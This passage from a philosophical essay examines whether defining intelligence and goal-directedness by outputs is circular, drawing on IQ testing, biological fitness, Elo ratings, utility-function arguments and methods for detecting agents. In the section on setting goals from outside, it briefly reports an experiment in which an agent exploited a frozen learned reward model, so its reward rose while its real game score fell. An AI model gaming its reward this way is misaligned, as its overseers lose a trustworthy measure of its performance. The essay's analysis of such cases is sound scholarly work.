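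Boring used the definition differently. He began with observations. People get very different scores on the same test, and they can't change their scores much by trying again. A different test puts them in roughly the same order. Children improve until about age 14, on average, but mostly keep their rank among children their age. None of this is true by definition. If scores had varied widely between sittings, or if each test had produced a different order, doing well in a test would not have been a stable capacity.

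Boring called his definition narrow and meant it to hold only until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it. His method was to calculate how closely test scores correlate with other achievements. The tests of his time were batteries of smaller tests, for arithmetic, verbal relations and so on, which correlated with one another, though less closely than whole batteries did. He concluded that each smaller test drew partly on a special ability and partly on a "common factor", which the psychologist Charles Spearman had already called *g*, and that the special abilities more or less cancel out in a total score. He treated a correlation of 60 per cent as a sign that an ability consists of about 60 per cent intelligence, whereas a statistician today would square the correlation and conclude that intelligence accounts for 36 per cent of the variation. But the correlations themselves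 are findings that could have turned out differently. A teacher who expects a pupil to learn algebra quickly because of a high score in a vocabulary test is making a prediction that can fail.

Walter Lippmann, a journalist and prominent critic of the tests, had questioned whether they measured anything in the usual sense. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, Lippmann (1922) wrote that an intelligence test is not a measure like a foot rule, because people have learned to isolate length wherever it occurs, in an army of soldiers or a heap of bricks. "She reached the top shelf because she is tall" is informative because we can measure her height with a ruler, without any shelf. Psychologists had no such separate way to measure intelligence. Boring's correlations were a partial substitute, since they showed that whatever helped people in one test also helped them in others.

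Boring was less careful when he defended the tests against critics. Some complained that the tests rewarded speed and were unfair to people who work slowly but accurately. He replied that intelligence is like power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time, and that a special ability is like a machine that uses the power. In his analogy, people with less power have to drive up a hill in low gear and arrive later. This definition makes speed part of what "intelligence" means, so the complaint can no longer be stated as a criticism of the tests.

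Boring applied the same idea to army surgeons who were good at their jobs but had low scores. He thought this meant only that they had become competent relatively late. Records of the surgeons' careers could have confirmed or refuted this, but he cited none. If a skilled surgeon's low score is always taken as proof that the skill came late, and nobody checks when it came, then no surgeon can count as evidence against the tests.

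The definition also conflicts with how many researchers interpret the Flynn effect, which Chen discusses. Intelligence test scores rose by between 5 and 25 points from one generation to the next, but these researchers doubt that people became so much more intelligent. If intelligence is simply what the tests test, their doubt makes no sense, because a rise in scores *is* a rise in intelligence. But the doubt does make sense, so they must mean something other than the score by "intelligence".

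Chen reports Carnap's description of some psychological studies in which researchers defined a quantity exactly in terms of a test, found no laws connecting it with anything else, and eventually dropped the concept. The concept of IQ survived because IQ scores correlate with school achievement, among other things. This connection is less secure for AI systems. Researchers have built programs specifically to solve IQ puzzles, and a program's training data may contain material very similar to the test. Such a program's score may predict little beyond the test. Saying that the program scored well because it is intelligent would then only restate that it scored well, even if saying the same of a schoolchild would be informative.

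### Survival of the fittest

Biologists have faced the same charge over natural selection, a theory with far more evidence behind it. Darwin used natural selection, which he also called "the survival of the fittest", to explain how species evolve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that whether this explains anything depends on what "fitness" means. If the fittest organisms are simply defined as the ones that survive in the greatest numbers, the principle is true by definition and doesn't explain why they survive.

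Susan Mills and John Beatty replied in 1979 that fitness is a propensity. An organism's fitness, in their view, is the number of offspring it can be expected to have in its environment, which may differ from the number it actually has. Consider identical twins who grew up in the same surroundings. Suppose each has a one in four chance of no offspring, a one in two chance of two, and a one in four chance of four. The expected number for each is

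¼ × 0 + ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 = 2.

If one twin then has four offspring and the other has none, the first is much fitter under a definition by results, even though nothing about the animals themselves explains the difference. Under the propensity definition, they are equally fit and the difference in offspring is due to luck.

"The fitter organism had more offspring" can now be false. Mills and Beatty compared it to "the soluble substance is dissolving", which is informative because a sugar lump in a dry cupboard is soluble but isn't dissolving. Defining intelligence by behavioural ability instead of results makes the same change, and it answers the objection that the explanation is empty in the same way.

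Defining fitness as a propensity does not yet supply a good explanation. Byerly (1986), in *Fitness As a Function*, objects that a propensity to dissolve hardly explains why something dissolves, and that "at best it points to an explanation". He adds that chance was never the main problem. If an organism's traits and environment fixed the exact number of its offspring, the expected number would always equal the actual one. The distinction that Mills and Beatty rely on would then disappear, and "the fittest leave the most offspring" would look as empty as before. Yet natural selection would still operate, and biologists could still explain it.

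They would do so by describing the traits. Byerly keeps "fitness" for the actual rate at which a genotype, a particular genetic makeup, increases in a population, and writes this rate as a function of other things:

rate of increase = F(population size, adaptive traits, environment).

Dark moths, for instance, are harder for birds to see on trees blackened by soot, so in polluted woods they multiply faster than pale moths. Colour and soot explain the rate of increase, and an observer can check both without counting offspring. Sugar dissolves because of its molecular structure and properties of the water, such as its temperature.

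A similar function would explain an intelligent system's success by its goals, its environment and its capacities, such as memory and planning. "Intelligence" could then name the success without circularity. Byerly also gives a reason to doubt that the capacities amount to a single property. A key fits a lock because of its shape, which is a single property of the key alone, but organisms seem to have no single property that combines everything their traits contribute to reproduction, since a trait that helps in one place may harm in another. Likewise, an intelligent system's capacities might explain all its successes without any single inner property deserving the name "intelligence".

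Philosophers of biology still disagree about how much the propensity view can explain. In *Fitness and Explanation*, Cooper describes Alexander Rosenberg's objection that the view fails to make explanations by natural selection legitimate. Sober writes in *Two Faces of Fitness* that Beatty and Mills, the latter by then publishing as Finsen, criticized their own proposal ten years later. They asked, among other things, why fitness should depend on a single generation. An animal with ten sterile young has more offspring than one with three fertile young, but it will have no grandchildren. Legg and Hutter met the same difficulty when the number of rounds determined whether the steady agent or the explorer ranked higher.

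Millstein (2016), in *Probability in Biology*, defends a version of the view that allows for any specified number of generations. Her definition also makes fitness an ability "based on heritable physical traits". This helps answer the charge of circularity, because anyone who calls an organism fit is then committed to the existence of traits that account for its prospects. If biologists looked for such traits and found none, the attribution would have been wrong. But calling an organism fit implies only that these traits exist, and biologists still have to find them.

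### Ratings built only from results

The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, rates chess players by nothing except whom they played and how each game ended. In its usual modern form, it predicts that a player whose rating is *d* points above an opponent's will on average score

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

points per game, where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. After each game, the player's rating goes up or down in proportion to the difference between the actual and the predicted score. If the factor of proportion is 20 and a player with a predicted score of 0.76 wins, the rating rises by 20 × 0.24, or about 5 points. A loss would lower it by about 15. Openings, memory and hours of study do not enter the calculation.

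Suppose A is rated 200 points above B, B is rated 200 points above C, and A and C have never played each other. The ratings already give a prediction for their first match.

| Pairing | Rating difference | Predicted points for the stronger player, per point for the weaker | Predicted score per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 200 | 3.16 | 0.76 |
| B against C | 200 | 3.16 | 0.76 |
| A against C | 400 | 10 | 0.91 |

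The third column shows how the prediction arises. A difference of 200 rating points means that the stronger player should score about 3.16 (√10) points for every point the weaker one scores. These ratios multiply along the chain from A to C, so the stronger of those two should score 10 points for every point the other scores. That is 10 of every 11 points, or about 0.91 per game.

A should therefore score about 91 in a hundred-game match against C. Luck can change this by a few points, but would hardly ever bring it below 80. If A scored only 76, no better than against B, the ratings would be wrong, provided they were based on enough earlier games to be precise.

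The rating system assumes that a single number per player is enough to predict how all of them will do against one another. Some results would refute that assumption, and not only the particular ratings. Suppose A scores 76 out of a hundred against B, B scores 76 against C, and C scores 76 against A. The first two matches put A 400 points above C, but the third puts C 200 points above A, so no set of ratings can fit all three. This could happen if each player's style were especially effective against one of the others, as in rock, paper, scissors.

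The assumption rules out more possible results when there are more players. Ten players form 45 pairings, but only nine rating differences are needed to place them on one scale, so the scores in the other 36 pairings could contradict the ratings. Two players form only one pairing, and if they have played a single match in which both won some games, some rating difference will fit the score exactly. Saying that A won that match because A has the higher rating only restates the result, although the same rating can be used to make a testable prediction about their next match.

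A chess rating is thus defined entirely by outputs and is still one of Ryle's inference tickets. It can't describe a mechanism, since a person and a search program may have the same rating. We can't even quite infer from it that the cause of the scores is in the player, because if a friend secretly signalled the best moves to A in every game, A's rating would predict A's scores just as well.

Universal intelligence can be less useful than a chess rating for this kind of prediction because it is a total over all environments, and a high total does not imply success in any particular one. In the toy case with three environments, agent A had the higher score but earned nothing in the third environment, where B earned the full reward, so anyone who used the scores to predict the winner there would have been wrong. The total supports predictions about single environments only if agents that do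 well in some of them tend to do well in others. Boring had evidence of this pattern among people who took his tests, but Legg and Hutter's formula neither contains nor requires it.

### Knowing the result without knowing the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky examines what a belief in somebody's intelligence predicts. He imagines a chess game between Garry Kasparov and a weaker grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky plays too badly to foresee either player's moves. In any position, he can only guess the move that looks strongest to him, and he would make the same guess for both players. His belief that Kasparov is more skilled therefore seems to predict nothing.

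Yudkowsky answers that the belief does have content, because it concerns the end of the game. Out of a vast number of possible final positions, he expects one in which Kasparov has won, and a draw or a win for Mr. G would count against the belief. The better he thinks Kasparov is than Mr. G, the more probability he gives to a Kasparov win. The Elo formula expresses the same kind of belief in numbers.

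He makes the same point about the friend who drives him to the airport by an unpredictable route. He would still expect to arrive if the friend's house were in another part of the city, but he needs to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the city. If any of these were missing, he could no longer count on arriving, and a skilful driver who wanted him to miss the flight would make arrival less likely. So we can predict a result from someone's ability only if we also know their goal.

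Yudkowsky found it remarkable that anyone can predict the outcome of a process but none of its steps. Several readers pointed out that this happens without any intelligence. A commenter on *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later repost of the essay, gave the example of a fair coin, where nobody can predict a single toss but the share of heads in a thousand tosses will almost certainly be between 45 and 55 per cent. Another reader mentioned a pinball, which bounces off the bumpers along a path nobody can calculate and reliably ends up in the hole at the bottom, and attributed this to gravity rather than intelligence.

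One comment on *Belief in Intelligence* replied that the pinball's path can be predicted from the chances of its bouncing left or right at each point, without considering where it will end up. Predicting Kasparov's win requires knowing that he is trying to win, unless one knows the exact probability of every move by both players in every position and can calculate the likely winner from those. Nobody knows this about Kasparov. An observer who knows as little about chess as Yudkowsky can use Kasparov's goal and ability to make a prediction that the observer could not make by guessing individual moves.

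A different reader saw nothing strange in this, because it happens with every control system. With a thermostat set to 20 °C, people can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and the number of visitors. The result is steady *because* the actions vary with the circumstances, and the same holds for the driver and Kasparov. The reader added that engineers know exactly how a thermostat selects its actions, whereas hardly anybody knows how Kasparov selects his, and that the prediction about Kasparov rests on his record of beating ordinary masters.

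The comparison is sound, and it shows the limits of Yudkowsky's reply. A belief in Kasparov's skill uses past games to predict new ones, so it does more than restate that he won. But it doesn't explain how he wins, and being able to predict a result without predicting the steps doesn't prove intelligence, since we can do the same with a thermostat. A thermostat lacks range, though, and can keep a room warm but can't respond to a burst pipe.

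### What a behavioural definition leaves to be explained

A definition that describes only behaviour can specify what an explanation has to account for, so it need not compete with that explanation. Coelho Mollo (2022) takes this approach in *Intelligent Behaviour*. He calls a system intelligent if its behaviour is often enough general, flexible, goal-directed and adaptive. This means that the behaviour must suit many different circumstances, change appropriately when they change, serve goals that the system plausibly has, and improve with experience.

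He confines himself to behaviour to avoid deciding in advance which species, or which kinds of machinery, can be intelligent. His characterisation is operational, a practical way for biologists, psychologists and AI researchers to pick out the same phenomena. He does not claim that it captures the essence of intelligence, and he expects it to fail in some unusual cases. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, shows hardly any behaviour, so researchers must rely on other evidence, such as signs that the person would still behave intelligently if their body allowed it.

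Success alone does not meet these conditions. Coelho Mollo excludes systems that behave suitably once or twice when luck or coincidence is a better explanation, which rules out Ana's checkmate. He also excludes a system that can only recognise objects in pictures, however well it does so. Deep Blue chose winning moves, and he grants it a narrow kind of rationality, but he does not count it as intelligent. "Deep Blue won because it was intelligent" is therefore false under his characterisation.

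The word "intelligent" also has to be selective to be useful. Some researchers call bacteria, fungi and plants slightly intelligent. Coelho Mollo prefers a threshold, because "cognitive" already covers such simple systems if they have the right internal processes, and calling them slightly intelligent as well adds almost nothing. He leaves it to experiments to determine whether any plant passes the threshold.

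Once researchers have identified a system whose behaviour counts as intelligent, they can ask how it produces that behaviour. A popular answer in cognitive science is that it computes with internal representations, states that stand for things in the world, such as food or predators. Coelho Mollo argues that this answer is too general to explain what makes intelligent behaviour special, because rigid habits and perceptual biases also involve representations. He suggests that highly flexible behaviour depends on representations that a system can store, reuse and combine in new ways, roughly as speakers combine words into sentences. An animal that only needs to find its way around might manage with something more like a map.

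This hypothesis could be wrong, since researchers might find a highly flexible system whose internal states do not combine this way. Even if it is right, Coelho Mollo considers it only part of the explanation, because bodies, language and written notes also contribute to what people can do. The hypothesis is not circular, because behaviour and representations are different things, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

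His approach answers the charge only if "intelligent" describes what needs explaining. Suppose a crow opens an unfamiliar box, and a biologist says it succeeded because it is intelligent. If the biologist has seen the same crow solve many other problems, the remark connects the new success with a known pattern and makes luck a less likely explanation. It does not explain the pattern, because opening the box is one more instance of it. Coelho Mollo wants to use the concept both as something to explain and as an explanation, but as an explanation it can do no more than "brittle" does in Ryle's example.

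Yudkowsky's and Coelho Mollo's replies both depend on an independent way to identify a system's goals. In chess this is easy, since the rules determine what a win is and players nearly always want one. But suppose Kasparov lost to a child, and an admirer insisted that he must have wanted to lose. If Kasparov had promised the child's parents an exciting game, the admirer would have some evidence. Without such evidence, the belief in Kasparov's skill would again be vacuous. Every policy maximises some utility function, so an observer who chooses the goal after the game can always find one that the loser achieved.

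## Why any behaviour can be counted as perfect success

An admirer who wants to excuse Kasparov's loss to a child can easily find a goal that Kasparov achieved, because a simple recipe produces such a goal for every possible player, including a rock.

### A utility function for any policy

Take any policy, and assume for now that it never acts at random. The recipe has three steps.

1. Consider every history that could occur, meaning every possible sequence of observations and actions.
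2. Assign a utility of 1 to each history in which every action is the one the policy prescribes at that point. Assign 0 to all other histories.
3. Compare policies by their expected utility. An agent that follows the chosen policy gets 1 whatever happens, and no history is worth more than 1, so no other policy can do better.

The policy is therefore optimal, and the proof works for a stupid policy as well as for a clever one. A chess program that always plays the alphabetically first legal move would lose nearly every game. But the recipe assigns a utility of 1 to games in which all the program's moves follow that rule, so the program has the highest possible expected utility. Kasparov, playing in its place, would get a utility of 0 once he broke the rule to play a better move.

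A rock has an even simpler policy, which is to do nothing after any history. Rolling when kicked does not count as an action of the rock, because the kicker causes it. The recipe gives a utility of 1 to every history in which the rock has done nothing, so the rock achieves its goal perfectly. If an observer may infer a system's goals from its behaviour in this way, then every system achieves its goals perfectly, and saying that a system does so is vacuous. This is true even of a policy that acts at random. The observer can give a utility of 1 to every history in which each action is one that the policy might have chosen, which makes the policy optimal, though others may do equally well.

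Defining intelligence by behavioural ability instead of results dealt with Ana's lucky checkmate, but it doesn't help here because the recipe applies to the whole policy, including the policy's behaviour in situations that never occur.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, used a version of the recipe to argue that some reward function would lead an AI system to behave acceptably. Let H be the set of histories in which the system behaves acceptably. If H is not empty, one can reward the system every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H. The best policy will then stay within H. If H contains only the histories that fit one policy, that policy is the best.

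The reward has to depend on the whole history. Suppose a policy is to quit a game in the third round, but to keep playing if the game continues. If the reward depended only on the latest action, a player could refuse to quit, lose one reward and then collect many more in later rounds. Under Leike and colleagues' rule, one wrong action ends all further reward.

### What coherence arguments leave open

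Also in 2018, the AI researcher Rohin Shah used the recipe to criticise a popular line of reasoning about advanced AI that starts from coherence arguments. These arguments are meant to show that an agent must act as if it maximised expected utility, or else give up something it values for nothing. For example, suppose a collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a penny for each trade she likes. A dealer can offer her three trades in turn, after which she has her original stamp back and is three pennies poorer.

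A highly capable AI would avoid such losses, so some people concluded that it would be goal-directed. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, explains being goal-directed as "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely". *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* restates Shah's objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so a system can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed. The comment accepts this argument but holds that it leaves out an important connection between coherence and goals.

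Even the collector's trades don't prove she is incoherent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that ranks that history above all others. Perhaps the collector enjoys trading and thinks three trades are well worth three pennies. Grace argues against Shah that coherence arguments still imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. Such a force would be a substantial fact about how agents tend to develop, but the claim that a system maximises some utility function would still, on its own, rule out no behaviour.

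An obvious remedy is to let utility depend only on the outcome, not on the actions that led to it. If the collector cares only about which stamp and how many pennies she ends up with, and prefers more pennies, her trades were a mistake. The alphabetical chess program no longer looks perfect either. Assuming that its goal is to lose doesn't help, because a program designed to lose would do so more reliably.

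The rock still passes, because an observer can say that it wants to be exactly where it is. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* called this kind of goal the "just sit here being a table" utility function. The remedy also assumes something about what the system cares about, and the assumption is sometimes wrong. For example, a dancer can finish where she started and still have achieved what she wanted.

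Another comment there describes a ball that rolls down a hill and lands in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one, and ten times as often as in a small one. An observer could derive a utility function from these frequencies by treating them as a sign of how much the ball "values" each hole, but using that function to measure how well the ball does would be circular.

### One policy, opposite goals

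*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that an observer who knows a system's complete policy still cannot always determine its true goal. In practice, nobody thinks that a chess program wants to play in alphabetical order, and people often infer each other's goals correctly from behaviour.

An agent's policy can be modelled as p(R), where the reward function R specifies what the agent wants and the planner p turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's skill and biases. An observer who knows only the policy has to infer both p and R from it, and any reward function will fit if paired with a suitable planner. For example, a planner that always returns the observed policy, whatever the reward, is compatible with every possible goal.

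A chess champion's moves could be explained in three ways.

| Planner | Reward | What the champion's wins amount to |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | R, which is high for a win and low for a loss | Complete success |
| Perfectly bad | −R, which is high for a loss and low for a win | Complete failure |
| Ignores the reward and follows a fixed policy | 0 for everything | Neither, since the champion wants nothing |

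A perfectly bad planner always does what a perfect planner would do for the opposite reward. If the champion wants to lose but always picks the worst move for losing, each move is the best one for winning. This is true in every position and under any rules, so neither watching more games nor changing the rules of chess can show whether the champion is perfect at trying to win or perfectly bad at trying to lose. An output-based definition that scores an agent by how well it achieves its own goals could therefore give the champion the highest score, the lowest or none.

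The doctoral student who does crosswords instead of finishing her dissertation is a more realistic case. Perhaps she wants to finish but has a weak will, or perhaps she wants to do crosswords and plans very well. She says she wants to finish, and most people would believe her. But talking is also behaviour, and the second explanation still fits if she also likes saying such things. Economists who infer preferences from choices assume that people choose rationally, which would favour the second explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann object that failing to reach an achievable goal doesn't imply wanting to fail.

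### Why the simplest explanation does not settle it

Scientists normally prefer simple explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann find that this preference doesn't favour the sensible explanation of behaviour over a contrived-sounding one, such as a perfectly bad planner. They measure the simplicity of each pair of planner and reward by the length of its shortest program, as Legg and Hutter do for environments.

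If a planner and a reward together fit the behaviour, applying the planner to the reward gives the policy. That instruction is short, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. A planner that ignores the reward and follows the policy takes only slightly longer to describe than the policy, so it is close to the simplest explanation possible. The same is true of a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, if the reward is 1 for whatever the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. Negating both the planner and the reward adds only two minus signs, so the negative version of any pair is nearly as simple.

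The planner that ignores its reward can be almost as short as the sensible explanation, "she wants to win at chess." This planner has to contain the champion's whole policy, but it can store the policy as a program that works out which moves win and then plays them. Such a program is far shorter than a list of her moves.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation of real people's behaviour is more complex than its rivals, because it has to specify exactly how people fall short of rationality. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include the size of this effect and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as irrational. Cultures and individuals disagree about this, and one person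 may give different answers depending on the order of the questions.

Simplicity also depends on the programming language, as it did for universal intelligence. Someone could invent a language in which the true explanation of human behaviour is the single symbol "0". But they would already need to know the true explanation to design that language.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to value or what counts as roughly rational, and that no observation can supply them. They note that people often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, so they must share such assumptions. The result means that whether an agent achieves its goals cannot be a fact about its behaviour alone, but it gives no reason to distrust everyday judgments about goals and mistakes.

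### Setting the goal from outside

Legg and Hutter avoid this difficulty by letting the environment set the reward. The alphabetical program then loses at chess like any other bad player, and nobody can count its losses as successes by changing the goal. This approach adds to the outputs a standard that someone chooses before looking at them. The resulting score measures success at assigned tasks and doesn't show whether the system has goals of its own.

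The person who sets the standard also has to get it right. Leike and colleagues observe that games come with a score but most useful tasks do not, so they propose training a reward model, a program that learns from a user's feedback how good each outcome is. They reproduce an experiment in which researchers trained such a model on an Atari game, froze it, and then trained a new agent to maximise the reward it gave. The agent found ways to exploit the model, so its reward rose while its score in the game plummeted. Someone who chose the model as the standard would conclude that the agent kept getting better at achieving its goal, while someone who chose the game score would conclude the opposite.

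### Goals as useful descriptions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed instead that whether to take the intentional stance towards something depends on how well it works. Taking this stance means predicting the thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. It works badly for a falling stone, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why the stone's path is a parabola, while Newton's laws do.

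In 2016, the computer scientist Richard Sutton used this idea to complete McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. The definition requires a way to tell which systems have goals. Sutton's answer, as Matuschak summarises it in *Rich Sutton*, is that a goal-seeking system is one that is more usefully understood in terms of its outcomes than its mechanisms. For example, people who live in a house do best to think of the thermostat as trying to keep the rooms at a certain temperature, while a technician repairing it does better to think about its parts.

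Sutton's criterion excludes the rock because saying "it wants to do nothing" is no more useful than saying "it does nothing". But it also makes having a goal depend on the observer as well as the system. The same thermostat has a goal for the family but not for the technician. If intelligence requires goals, a machine could likewise stop being intelligent for an engineer who came to understand it.

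Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the stance into a calculation. Their observer has two kinds of hypothesis about a system. A device hypothesis states directly how the system responds to its inputs. An agent hypothesis names a goal and assumes that the system takes the best action for it, apart from random errors at some unknown rate. The observer starts by giving both kinds a probability of one half, and then uses Bayes' rule:

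P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

They tested this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent hypotheses were that the triangle wanted to reach one of the balloons. The device hypotheses were rules that determine its next move from its last move and whatever is directly in front of it.

| Path of the triangle | Favoured description | Approximate odds |
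|---|---|---|
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, though 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| In circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 100 million to 1 |
| At random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

These results agree well with intuition, and they show that a system can pursue a goal clumsily and still count as an agent. The recipe's utility functions don't affect these results because they are not among the four goals. An observer who wanted to include them could give less weight to goals with longer descriptions, so that a utility function that copies out a complicated policy would get very little weight.

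But whether the triangle counts as an agent or a device depends on which hypotheses the observer considers. On another path, the triangle first headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. If agents had to keep the same goal throughout, the device description fitted this path about a trillion times better than the agent description. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change their goal occasionally, the agent description fitted far better. They accept that the result depends on the hypotheses, and call their definition of agency relative.

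A more general version, which allows every computable device and goal, is open to the same trick that kept the reward-ignoring planner short. A device description can begin with a program that works out what an agent with a given goal would do, so it never needs to be much longer than the agent description. The odds in favour of an agent therefore could not rise above a fixed limit, however long the observer watched. Taking computing time into account penalises device descriptions that use this trick, but agent hypotheses are not penalised for the time their planning takes, so everything may then look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on complicated goals, though the observer must decide how heavy.

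### Changing what the actions do

A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as anything could, but it isn't trying to. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, argue that Orseau and colleagues' method might mistake such a rock for an agent, because it uses only what a system actually does. The worry is reasonable for complicated objects that happen to produce exactly the right outputs, but the rock is a weak example because "it stays put" is a very short device description.

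Kenton and colleagues instead count a system as an agent if it would change its policy once its actions had different effects. The rock would do the same thing in a wider pipe, so it is not an agent by this definition. A company that sets a price to maximise profit would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices.

Their main example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice, so it ends up on the side it chose with a probability of 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

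0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

compared with 0.3 if it chooses left. Now suppose an experimenter moves the cheese, so that it is on the left nine times out of ten, and lets the mouse find this out over many trials. If the mouse is after the cheese, it will switch to the left. It should also switch if the cheese stays on the right and the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse slips three times out of four.

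These experiments provide information that a record of behaviour in one environment lacks. Under the recipe, a mouse that always goes right could have "go right" as its goal, but that goal no longer fits if the mouse changes sides whenever the cheese or the ice gives it a reason to. The experiments show that the cheese matters to the mouse, but we can conclude that it likes cheese only if we assume that it plans sensibly. A mouse that hated cheese and always chose the worst plan for its goals would change sides on exactly the same occasions.

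Under this definition, a thermostat by itself is not an agent. If someone replaced the heater it controls with a cooler, it would carry on as before and make the room colder and colder. The thermostat together with its designers does count as an agent, because they would have built it differently for a cooler. Kenton and colleagues say much the same of a program that has learned a game by trial and error and then stopped learning. The training process would have produced a different policy in a different game, but the finished program generally can't adapt. In their view, simple agents owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that created them. If intelligence required passing this test, however, a finished chess program that beats everyone would not count as intelligent.

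Kenton and colleagues' causal models contain ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position, and "mechanism variables" that determine how the ordinary ones behave, such as how slippery the ice is. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) points out that Kenton and colleagues don't define what makes a variable a mechanism, and that one can write essentially the same model with or without such variables. In the mouse example, their algorithm finds an agent only in the version with mechanism variables. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* therefore bases its own measure on ordinary causal models, which don't require this choice. Researchers still have to decide which variables to include, though, and a model that leaves out the cheese can't show that the mouse is looking for it.

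### Pushing the system off course

Another way to test for a goal is to disturb the system and see whether it gets back on course. Kenton and colleagues quote a 2020 definition by Flint, who calls something an optimising system if it "moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations". The rock fails this test because it stays wherever a walker's kick leaves it, so different kicks lead to different final positions. The driver on the way to the airport passes, because if a road is closed, the driver takes a detour and still gets there.

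A marble in a bowl passes too, since it returns to the bottom after every push. One could rate it lower because it copes with few kinds of disturbance and would not return if someone tipped the bowl over, but that rating would depend on which disturbances count and how much weight each one has. Legg and Hutter faced the same kind of choice when they weighted environments.

Kenton and colleagues add that Flint's definition leaves open which part of the system is the agent and which is its environment. Flint suggested a further property, redirectability, which is the ability to point the system at a different target. Kenton and colleagues doubt that this identifies the agent, because changing almost any part of the system will change the outcome. For example, the marble will settle somewhere else if someone dents the bowl.

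### Looking for a search inside

A screw-on lid keeps water in a bottle much more reliably than no lid or a lid with a hole in it. Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* uses this example against definitions under which a system optimises a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or acted randomly. The lid meets this condition, but it is only a rigid object made by someone who wanted to keep the water in.

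Filan admits that the lid doesn't refute Yudkowsky's view, because the lid is more simply described as a rigid object of a certain shape than as an optimiser. His second example is his own liver, which is too complicated for that reply to work. His liver isn't optimising his bank balance, even though he would be dead and earn nothing without it, and it is hard to think of anything it could do differently that would make him much richer.

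One commenter suggested that an optimiser succeeds in a wider range of circumstances. A superintelligent bottle cap with mechanical arms would stay on the bottle even if people tried hard to remove it, whereas an ordinary cap would not. Another proposed that an optimiser must sense the state of something, have at least two options for affecting it, and use what it senses to choose between them in a way that tends to improve the result. A bottle cap fails this test because it senses nothing. A liver senses the blood but not its owner's bank account, so it doesn't count as optimising the account. This proposal refers to the system's internal organisation, though only in outline.

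In a later post, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan argued that comparing what happens with and without a system can also miss real optimisers. Suppose a gardener works hard to keep her roses alive, and a neighbour is secretly ready to take over if she ever stops. The roses would do just as well without her, so the comparison would miss her, even though she is trying to keep them alive.

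Filan concludes that a definition of optimisation should refer to the algorithm inside the system. Gradient ascent, for example, repeatedly adjusts a set of numbers to increase some quantity. Anyone who reads the code can tell that it optimises, because each step increases the quantity a little. Under the intentional stance, knowing the code might make it less of an optimiser, but Filan's definition avoids this problem. An engineer could also check whether a program optimises before running it, which matters if the program might be dangerous.

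This solution replaces an output-based definition with one that depends on internal workings, but nobody has yet stated it precisely. In a later review of his post, Filan wrote that, as far as he knew, no definition of the kind he wanted had been developed. One difficulty is deciding what counts as a search. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, includes a network that can choose good moves without looking ahead. Orseau and colleagues note that a mechanical description of this network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is short and describes its play well. If having a goal requires an explicit search through possible moves, the network has no goal when it plays on its own. If a less obvious kind of search is enough, showing that the network has a goal means finding that search in those numbers.

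## Separating intelligence from money, tools and luck

Suppose two sisters each open a bakery to make a profit. The elder inherited a shop on a busy street with a good oven, and a friend at the flour mill warns her when prices are about to rise. The younger rents a room in a back lane. If the elder earns twice as much, her thinking may be part of the reason, but so may her money, location, oven, friend's tips or a summer that brought tourists to her street. Even though the sisters' goal is clear, anyone who defines intelligence by outputs still has to decide which of these causes count as part of her intelligence.

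Luck is the easiest to separate from intelligence, as long as it keeps changing. Over ten summers, good and bad seasons roughly cancel out, just as Ana's lucky checkmate would matter little over a hundred games. The inheritance was also luck, but it happened once and helps the elder sister every year, so watching her for longer doesn't remove its effect.

### The billion-dollar objection

Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition of intelligence, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", does not explicitly exclude wealth. *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources* objects that a billion dollars would vastly increase anyone's ability to achieve goals without making them more intelligent. The same is true of physical strength, good looks, charisma and powerful friends.

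A commenter replied that money belongs to the state of the world. In Legg and Hutter's formal framework, an agent is only a policy, and every policy faces the same environments, including some where it starts with a billion dollars and some where it starts with nothing. Similarly, in duplicate bridge every team plays the same hands, so nobody wins by getting better cards.

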